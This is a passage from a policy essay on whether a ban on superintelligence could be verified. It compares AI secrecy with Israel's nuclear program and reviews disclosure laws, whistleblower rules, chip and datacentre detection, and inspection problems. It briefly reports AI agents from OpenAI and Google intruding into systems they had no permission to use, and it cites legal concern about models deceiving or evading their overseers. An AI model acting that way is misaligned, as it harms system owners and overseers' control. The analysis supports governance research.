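A norm against superintelligence could make it normal for developers not to say whether they are building it. At present, a company can impress investors and recruits by saying that it is. The MIRI draft forbids even seeking to develop superintelligence, so under it the same statement would admit a violation. Developers that had given up would stop making the statement, and so would those that were cheating. Other governments therefore could not tell from a developer's silence whether it had stopped, at the time when they most needed to know.

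This effect would be weaker under a norm that only required developers to declare what their systems can do, as the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call in November 2026 promised to do. Developers could still talk about their ambitions without admitting to a violation, and a developer that stopped disclosing what its systems can do would be breaking the rule.

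## Could a company keep such a program to itself?

In 1968, Rabin could tell the Americans that visitors to Dimona were guests, because Israel was a sovereign state and could refuse to let them in. A company has no such right against its own government. Courts can order it to hand over records, and legislatures can require it to file reports.

A company also depends on people it does not control. Israel had only a few foreign suppliers, yet Norwegian officials told an American counterpart about the heavy water within months of selling it. A company building superintelligence would need investors who want to know how it spends their billions, a chipmaker that knows how many chips it has delivered, and employees who may join a competitor next year. It could require all of them to sign confidentiality agreements, but unlike a state, it could not prosecute them for treason.

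However, a company's home government can choose to protect it instead of exposing it. How much the government learns depends largely on disclosure law, which covers models that companies sell much more fully than models they keep to themselves.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies routinely use models inside their own organisations without releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which found that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

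Internal models also often have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers commonly give their own researchers versions that comply with any request. Developers may also let a model change experimental code or start training runs, which outside customers cannot do. The most valuable use of such a model may be helping to build its successor.

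When a company sells a model, customers, academics, journalists and competitors test it, and regulators can read their findings. An internal model has no outside users, so regulators know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where American regulators keep their own inspectors on site.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, though some of its duties start a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶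 operations, and most duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report on each new model by the time it "deploys" the model, which the bill defines as making it available to a third party. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments. A company that never deploys a model does not have to publish the report.

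Separate rules cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

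The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same provisions and adds a register. Large developers must file their names, offices, main owners and contacts, but they do not have to list their models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also has a register, and from 2028 it requires an annual independent audit. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The audit could make an undeclared program harder to run, because an outsider would check the company's internal conduct against its promises. But the company hires and pays the auditor, and can redact trade secrets and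 national security information before the state sees the report. The audit also covers only compliance with the act's requirements, which do not limit how capable a model may be.

### What the European Union might require

The EU's AI Act could apply to a program earlier, and its notification rule is the closest these laws come to a duty to declare one. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*. The act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that developers plan training and allocate computing in advance, so they may know before training is complete that a model will cross the threshold.

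The act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model "on the market", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a model that never leaves the company. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties apply if the internal processes are essential to such a product or service or affect people's rights in the EU.

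Pistillo's most persuasive argument for wider coverage relies on another sentence in the same recital, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for "own use", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also reads as possibly covering internal deployment. Staff can hardly use a model for research without building it into some kind of system, so on this reading most internal models would be covered. Pistillo still considers the question open. The Commission has published guidelines on these duties, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) says are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement of the act on them.

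A company that used a model to design its successor might claim one of the act's exemptions for research. The narrower exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, and Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial development should not qualify. The company would probably have a better defence if it kept the model and all its output out of Europe.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they have to give the Commission a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. For an internal model, officials would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

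| Law | What the public learns about an internal model | What officials learn | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Usually nothing | That the model will pass the threshold, if the act covers it | The Commission can ask for more |
| California SB 53 | General safety procedures | Confidential risk summaries, about every three months | None |
| New York RAISE Act | General safety procedures | The same summaries, and a register of developers | None |
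| Illinois SB 315 | General safety procedures (from 2028) and a redacted audit | The same summaries, and a register of developers | Annual audit from 2028 |

### What a company could still leave out

If a large Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only to design the next one, it does not have to tell the public that the model exists. It must have a published framework and send the state its risk summaries, but no rule requires it to send the state the model's test results.

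The company also has a lot of say over when its duties apply. Its framework must cover how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The company decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company can classify each change as minor.

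All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that hid a dangerous model behind a cover story like the textile plant could therefore be breaking the law. It would be legal to say "We do not comment on unreleased models," which is essentially Israel's policy.

A company could avoid even the risk summaries by keeping its revenue low. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, said when it launched in 2024 that its first product would be a superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan could raise billions from investors and have almost no revenue. It would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to file internal-use summaries, publish a framework or hire an auditor. Legislators included the revenue test to spare small businesses, but it also exempts a company whose only product is secret.

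The penalties are small for a company of this size. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations. These fines would hardly matter to a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions, although it might care about the lawsuit and the publicity.

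Officials also need to know that a violation has occurred. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish that a law covers a company, but often cannot demand that information until they have established it. The registers in New York and Illinois partly solve this by making companies identify themselves, but officials would still not know which model to ask about.

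### What companies disclosed in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. The manuscripts are unusually good public evidence of an internal capability, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. They also show that a company can have a model well ahead of what it sells. But OpenAI chose which results to publish and when, and readers cannot tell from the proofs alone how often the model failed or what it can do outside mathematics. OpenAI could legally have published nothing, because it had not made the model available to others and so had not "deployed" it under California's definition.

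OpenAI was slower to disclose a security incident. In June, one of its agents, an AI system that can take actions on a computer, gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. No reporting rule could have shortened the delay before OpenAI found out, because reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident.

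California already requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will soon require it within 72 hours. All three laws define such an incident as one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a government portal without hurting anyone would not normally meet that definition, so the Australian case probably would not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have to report it to state officials, and none of the three laws requires a company to tell the foreign government whose system its agent entered.

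Google took even longer to tell the public. A Gemini model carried out an intrusion in May, and Google confirmed it only after a press report in September. Google may have told others privately sooner, but without the press report, the public might still not know.

None of these cases is evidence of a hidden superintelligence program. The companies and their ambitions were already well known, OpenAI volunteered the mathematics, and breaking into a computer system does not require superintelligence. The two intrusions do show that a leading developer can go for weeks or months without disclosing something that outsiders would want to know, sometimes because it has not noticed. It is harder to say how long a company could hide something larger, because outsiders know only about the incidents that came out.

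A delay of a few months, though short next to Israel's decades, would matter a great deal during the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. A company that kept quiet for four months would make more than three years' worth of progress at the old rate before anyone else could respond.

### Employees who might talk

Vanunu's photographs revealed more about Dimona than years of American visits had. An AI company has many people who could do something similar.

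California bars developers from punishing some employees, whom the law calls "covered employees," for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response to the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

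California's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains the secret model may not qualify. They also do not cover disclosures to newspapers or foreign governments, which would be the most likely to make the program public. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's law does, and it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations, according to BillTrack50.

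Other Californian employees can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. It would not help someone who reported only that the company was close to superintelligence, because building superintelligence is legal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn", that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. A ban on superintelligence would help such employees, even if inspectors never found anything, by making the program itself a violation they could report.

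Outsiders can also learn what companies expect from open letters. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI workers, revealed no trade secrets, but it showed the public how close their employers thought they were to automating AI research. A company that wanted to keep its progress ambiguous would have to stop its staff from signing such letters, and people would notice if its employees' names were missing.

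Staff also change jobs often. Someone who would never call a regulator may still tell a new colleague that their old employer had a much better model. Companies try to limit this with confidentiality agreements, but these can go too far. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry.

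The number of people who know about a program matters a great deal. If each of them has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

| People who know | Chance of exposure within a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 10 percent |
| 200 | about 63 percent |
| 1,000 | over 99 percent |

The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and real employees influence one another. Still, the example shows why a company with a thousand researchers on a project could not expect to keep it secret for long. If AI systems did most of the research, a company might need only twenty people who understood how good its best model was, and it could pick the most loyal. Outsiders would most want to know about this ability to automate research, but fewer people would be able to tell them about it.

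### When the government knows and says nothing

The closest parallel to Israel is a government that knows what its own company has built and declines to admit it. The government could learn about the program as a customer or through a confidential briefing, and could then do much more to hide it than the company could alone.

American state laws already have exceptions that could let a company keep such a program secret. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract that forbade the company to tell anyone about a model could therefore override its duty to send California a risk summary. All three states also exclude the risks of lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact published documents to protect national security. The EU's AI Act does not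 apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

If the government classified the work, employees who talked would risk prison, as Vanunu did, rather than just a lawsuit. They could still report their concerns to a federal authority, but the federal government would be keeping the secret.

The company and the government could each protect the other from questions. Officials could truthfully say the government was not building superintelligence, because a private company was doing it. The company could say it was not free to discuss its government work. Israel's nuclear program had no private owner, so Israel had to rely on its definition of "introduce" and on American help.

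The government's position would be harder to defend than Nixon's was in 1969. Kissinger doubted, with some reason, that the United States could control Israel's program, but a government has far more power over a company on its own territory. If it knew about the program and let it continue, other countries would reasonably conclude that it approved, and they might suspect that it wanted the results for itself. Its silence would resemble American secrecy about targeted killing more than American silence about Dimona, because the government responsible for enforcing the rule would also benefit from the violation.

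There is no public evidence that any government is hiding a company's superintelligence program. The head of the National Security Agency spoke openly about the Mythos break-ins, but building Mythos violated no norm against such models, and the admission did the government little harm. A ban would give both the company and the government a reason to keep quiet.

California might be the first to notice if a company stopped sending its quarterly summaries because of a federal contract. An official at the state's Office of Emergency Services would see that they were missing and could ask why, but the company might say only that the reason was confidential.

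## Could other governments detect an undeclared program?

Unlike a Californian official, a foreign government has no right to ask a company for a missing report. It has to rely on satellite photographs, sales records, intercepted messages and people who reveal what they know.

Another government would want to know where the facility is, what its owner uses it for, and how capable the models trained there are. The United States had similar questions about Dimona. It identified the reactor in 1960, but its analysts remained unsure for years about what went on there, and outsiders still disagree about the size of Israel's nuclear arsenal.

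| What a rival wants to know | What might reveal it | What could remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facility is | Construction, power supply, cooling equipment, chip purchases | Whether it is an AI datacentre or some other large user of electricity |
| What the owner uses it for | Network traffic, the staff who work there, spies, inspections | Whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model |
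| How capable the models are | Tests of the model, published results, insiders | Almost everything, if the owner never releases the model |

### Signs of a large AI facility

A large cluster of AI chips needs a heavy-duty power connection. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cluster also needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Scher and colleagues note that sites with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips usually have visible electrical substations and give off enough heat to stand out in infrared images.

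In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellite detection becomes unreliable for datacentres below about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW datacentre fits into a fairly small building but needs an array of cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. Below 10 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. The estimate relies on one public study, in which software for classifying satellite images found every datacentre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are thin evidence for a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

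Electricity records can help, because a datacentre draws a lot of power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a datacentre. Israeli officials used a similar cover story in 1960, when they called Dimona a metallurgical research centre.

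Chip sales are easier to follow than sales of most goods because so few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips may be in China, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

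A government may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of all AI chips, though it looked just for large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends also questioning the companies that supply other specialised datacentre parts.

A program's staff could also give it away. In 1960 Henry Gomberg became suspicious partly because Israel was training more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. Leading AI research also depends on a small group of specialists. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, and If Anyone Builds It quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget. If several of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town, a foreign intelligence service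 would probably notice. Informants could help detect even a small facility, although it would have fewer people who might talk.

### How large is a training run?

A simple calculation shows which training runs would need a facility large enough for satellites to find. Suppose a developer uses H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that in practice. Suppose also that the run lasts 100 days and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. One chip then performs:

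0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing the size of the run by this figure gives the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. The table shows what a run at each limit would need.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Proposals with a ban above this size |
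|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Two |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | One |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | The MIRI draft |

The power figure is realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The number of chips is less certain. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use faster, less precise arithmetic and keep the chips busier, in which case a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 116,000 chips.

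Either way, a run of 10²⁷ is hard to miss. At 400 MW, it would use about as much electricity as 330,000 American homes, and forty times as much as the smallest facility that satellites reliably detect. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10²⁴. A run of that size needs only one twenty-fifth as much power as the smallest detectable facility, so satellites could not enforce the limit even on the day the agreement took effect. They also could not enforce the proposed ban on runs above 10²⁵.

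A larger cluster would also reach the MIRI limit sooner. With 10,000 chips, a developer could pass it in about three days. Inspectors who found the building a week later would be too late to stop the run. A single model of that size is unlikely to be dangerous, though, because the draft sets its limit low to leave a margin.

### How long would a limit last?

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for an equally good model will keep falling threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 290,000 chips and 400 MW today would take about 11,000 chips and 15 MW in three years. Its owner could then house it in any of many hundreds of ordinary datacentres. A 15 MW site is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

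The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released up to 2023. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. After a few years, the two ends of that range lead to very different estimates.

| Computing needed halves every | Fall per year | H100s needed after three years | Power | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough |
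|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 49,000 | 68 MW | 5.7 |
| About 8 months | 3-fold | 11,000 | 15 MW | 3.1 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2,000 | 3 MW | 2.0 |

A norm that other governments could police only from outside might therefore last two to six years, if a training run of 10²⁷ operations were enough for superintelligence. Nobody knows whether it is. If it took ten times as much, the norm would last about two years longer at the threefold rate.

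Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Another advance like that would suddenly shorten the norm's useful life by nearly two years, perhaps before other governments heard of it. *Mechanisms to Verify* reports that the work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 15 MW in the example would fall to less than 4 MW within three years.

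Governments could lower the limit each year as training becomes more efficient, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller facilities. If the MIRI draft's restrictions on research worked, efficiency would stop improving and the size of a dangerous training run would stay roughly the same.

### From the building to what happens inside it

A government that finds a large datacentre still has to work out what it is for. Power use, heat and network traffic offer some clues. With current methods, the chips in a cluster have to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer customers' questions, so the cabling shows whether a cluster could be used for training. But somebody has to go inside to examine the cabling, and a cluster built for training can also serve customers. Scher and colleagues think reliable assurance would probably require some combination of inspectors, cameras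 and monitoring devices on the chips.

It is even harder for other governments to judge how capable a model is. The amount of computing used to train it gives only a rough idea, which becomes less reliable as methods improve. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it spend longer on each problem, which requires no new training run that a rival could detect. The best evidence comes from testing the model. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could demand copies of models during and after training, but only from developers that had declared the work.

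Spies might obtain test results or internal messages. Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on such espionage, since they expect rival governments to be able to hack into each other's AI projects fairly easily. A government that learned about a program this way might be confident that it existed but unable to prove it to others without revealing how it knew.

### The observability objection

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which works only if the United States and China each know when the other is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) doubts that rivals would learn enough about each other's progress for this to work.

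Arnold thinks other governments will concentrate on chips, computing and datacentres, and miss advances in algorithms and data. He points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it performed so well for its cost. He also expects the work to be spread over many laboratories, and he thinks a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it and for leaders to decide what to do. Spying could also make matters worse, because agents who measure a rival's progress can steal its methods too, and the rival may not believe that they only wanted to measure it.

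Other governments could miss a secret program or attack the wrong site. Suppose an intelligence service watches 1,000 large datacentres, one of which houses a secret superintelligence project. Its analysts recognise the project 95 percent of the time, but they also mistake 2 percent of the ordinary sites for one. They would flag about 20 innocent datacentres along with the real project, so any flagged site would have less than a 5 percent chance of being the right one. The error rates are invented, but 1,000 is a reasonable figure for the number of large datacentres a service would have to watch. A government could sensibly request an inspection on evidence like this, but bombing a site would be reckless.

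Hendrycks and colleagues could rightly reply that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government may hold back if it thinks a rival might catch it. But false alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that might be sabotaged even when it complies has less to gain by complying.

Arnold's argument is strongest against schemes in which each side must monitor the other without its cooperation. If governments agreed to admit inspectors, site visits could resolve many false alarms.

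### What an inspector might learn

An inspection that reveals enough of a rival's activities to confirm that it is complying may also reveal weaknesses that could be exploited in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A government may refuse inspectors for this reason even if it has nothing to hide about the activity in question.

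The fear has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies the argument to AI. He begins with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

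Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermentation tank might contain beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many legitimate trade secrets. Daley thinks AI datacentres fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checked that a training run was below the limit could also learn how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis, and where its bottlenecks were.

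Better technology does not remove the problem, because an AI system that searches monitoring data for forbidden training can also use it to infer a laboratory's schedule. Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This makes the other side less certain, so its politicians demand more access, which increases the original fear. He would like monitoring equipment to report only whether the operator is complying, and to let the inspected government check what was reported. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a determined state.

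Coe and Vaynman's argument also gives reason to be cautious about inferring guilt from a refusal of inspection. Ben-Gurion refused international inspection of Dimona and was hiding a weapons program. But a government that kept foreigners out of a military datacentre might be hiding a superintelligence program or protecting ordinary military secrets, and its rivals would have trouble telling which.

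### What the MIRI draft would add

The MIRI draft tries to avoid relying on satellites by tracking chips. The coalition would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. It would take up to two years to find the remaining clusters of more than 16. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared datacentre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

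Inside a datacentre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network use, and repeat some of the owner's computations to check its declarations. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues hope that devices built into the chips could eventually do much of this, but think secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

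*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a check that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses at nuclear sites, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. At AI sites, they would look for hidden rooms full of chips. The Americans who toured Dimona, which had an undeclared underground plant, had no right to make such a check.

Checking research requires monitoring people, and the treaty text published by If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors interview researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors permanently in organisations that used to do AI research. These powers would make it harder to assemble a secret team, but they are intrusive and would be less useful if AI systems did most of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including several for finding secret projects, though it ranks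 them by informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

The draft partly addresses Arnold's concern. Tracking chips would show roughly how much computing a country could devote to a secret project, and moving small clusters into monitored sites would leave fewer places to watch. The draft's checks on training code would also help, because an unapproved method would be evidence of forbidden research, the kind of progress Arnold fears governments would miss.

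The draft deals less well with Coe and Vaynman's problem. It allows sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence datacentres, to have fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign without this concession. But a rival would most expect to find an undeclared program at these sites, and nobody has finished developing the automated devices that would monitor them.

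### How likely is discovery?

Published estimates mostly concern how large a datacentre must be for other governments to detect it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate datacentres with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Koopmanschap and Barten agree about 10,000 if the owner doesn't try to hide the facility. If the owner does, they cannot rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. On the assumptions used above, 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 290 days, while 10,000 would need nearly eight years unless methods improved.

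Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that the search for hidden chips need only succeed once. If inspectors can track every new chip, a secret project can use only the chips its owner hid before the agreement began, and those gradually break. If governments waited a few more years to agree, the untracked stock would be larger at the start. MIRI's team has guessed that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape detection. The low end would be a minor nuisance, while the high end would be enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months.

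AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and check each other's compliance. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the relevant computing is in large datacentres that governments could declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. They report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. In one version of the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips when the world has 200 million.

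That comparison is reassuring only while the open projects continue. Under an outright ban, everyone else would have stopped, so a project with 0.25% of the world's chips could eventually take the lead. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty" about how they would go.

Slow detection would also do more harm than it did at Dimona. American officials were late to recognise the reactor, but they recognised it more than six years before Israel assembled its first devices. A 400 MW datacentre takes long enough to build that other governments would probably notice it before it was finished. Once it was running, though, its owner could begin a secret training run at any time and finish about three months later. Daley argues that if other governments discover a forbidden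 run only after the owner has trained and copied the model, they learn of it too late to prevent it.

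## Would governments that found out stay silent?

A government that discovers a superintelligence program can publish the evidence, confront the owner in private, sabotage the work or let it continue. The United States tried private pressure on Israel and then let the program continue. Five conditions made that easier:

1. Israel was friendly. Nixon's advisers did not expect it to use the bomb against the United States.
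2. The program was hard to reverse. By September 1969 the State Department thought Israel might already have a bomb.
3. A confrontation would have been costly. Withholding the Phantoms would have caused an uproar at home and forced Nixon to explain himself.
4. The weapons threatened other countries much more than the United States, which mainly feared being drawn into a war.
5. Israel was willing to keep quiet. American silence would have achieved little if Israel had announced its arsenal.

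Of these conditions, the chance of reversing a program seems to have mattered more than whether the country was an ally. The United States also hid what it knew about India's program, though India was not an ally, and it stopped the program of its ally South Korea.

There is less historical evidence about the fourth condition. On Carnegie and Carson's list, none of the countries whose programs the United States hid had a missile that could reach American territory. When a real rival got the bomb, American leaders announced it. President Truman revealed the first Soviet test in September 1949, before Moscow had said anything. In 1964, Secretary of State Rusk told the public to expect China's first test more than two weeks before it happened. There was no nonproliferation treaty to protect then, but both cases suggest that governments rarely keep a dangerous rival's secrets just to avoid giving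 offense.

### A rival, an ally and a company at home

| Condition | Israel in 1969 | A rival's program | An ally's program | A domestic company's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly owner | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | Yes | Yes, without sabotage or force | Less so, if it needs imported chips | No |
| Costly confrontation | Yes | Yes, perhaps extremely | Somewhat | Yes, politically and economically |
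| Threatens others more | Yes | No | Doubtful | Officials may think so |
| Owner will keep quiet | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |

If the United States found an undeclared program in China, it would have little reason to tolerate it. It already criticises Chinese AI companies in public. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's model. China still took part in talks on AI later that month.

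Governments sometimes hide what a rival is doing. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American aircraft. They kept this from the public, who might have demanded a wider war. A president who discovered a Chinese superintelligence program and had no good way to stop it might stay silent for the same reason. Unlike Nixon, who had decided to accept Israel's bomb, he would be trying to gain time to respond.

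An ally's program looks more like Israel's, but the United States would have more leverage over it. The ally would probably need American-designed chips, which the United States could stop supplying. The program would also probably threaten Americans at least as much as anyone else. Kissinger could argue that Israel's bomb would have international effects only once it became public knowledge, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control in London would endanger Americans whether or not anyone had announced it. The United States would most likely stay silent in public and press the ally hard in private, unless the ally offered to share the system.

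A government can most easily stop a company in its own country, because it can pass a law or go to court, so silence would be a choice. Some officials already have a motive for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who believes this has a reason to leave a secret American program alone and hope that China doesn't hear about it.

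### Adding the cost of a completed program

In the earlier example about exposing a violation, a completed program counted as one violation, the same as a bystander's decision to start one in response. That may be reasonable for small nuclear arsenals, but a finished superintelligence could do far more harm than another government's decision to begin work. Here the completed program counts as *K* violations, while the bystander's decision still counts as one. The other invented figures stay the same, and exposure has a 10 percent chance of making the owner stop.

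If the enforcer stays silent, the owner finishes, and each of the five bystanders has a 5 percent chance of following. The expected cost is:

*K* + 5 × 0.05 = *K* + 0.25

If the enforcer exposes the program, there is a 90 percent chance that the owner carries on anyway, and each bystander's chance of following then rises to 25 percent. If the owner stops, it falls to 2 percent. The expected cost is:

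0.9 × (*K* + 1.25) + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.9*K* + 1.135

| *K* | Cost of silence | Cost of exposure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.04 | Silence |
| 5 | 5.25 | 5.64 | Silence |
| 10 | 10.25 | 10.14 | Exposure |
| 100 | 100.25 | 91.14 | Exposure |

The two choices have the same expected loss when *K* is about 8.9, and exposure is better above that. Exposure adds 0.885 to the expected loss from reactive violations but has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding *K*. For other chances of reversal, *p*, the break-even value of *K* is 1/*p* − 1.15, which is about 2.2 if exposure has a 30 percent chance of working and about 99 if it has a 1 percent chance.

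The enforcer could also press the owner privately. If that has the same 10 percent chance of success, the expected loss is 0.9*K* + 0.25, which is lower than for either silence or exposure whatever *K* is. Exposure can be better than private pressure only if publicity makes the owner more likely to stop. If publicity raised the chance from 10 to 15 percent, exposure would be better once *K* exceeded about 17. A large *K* is therefore a strong reason to act, but less so to go public.

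### How large is *K*?

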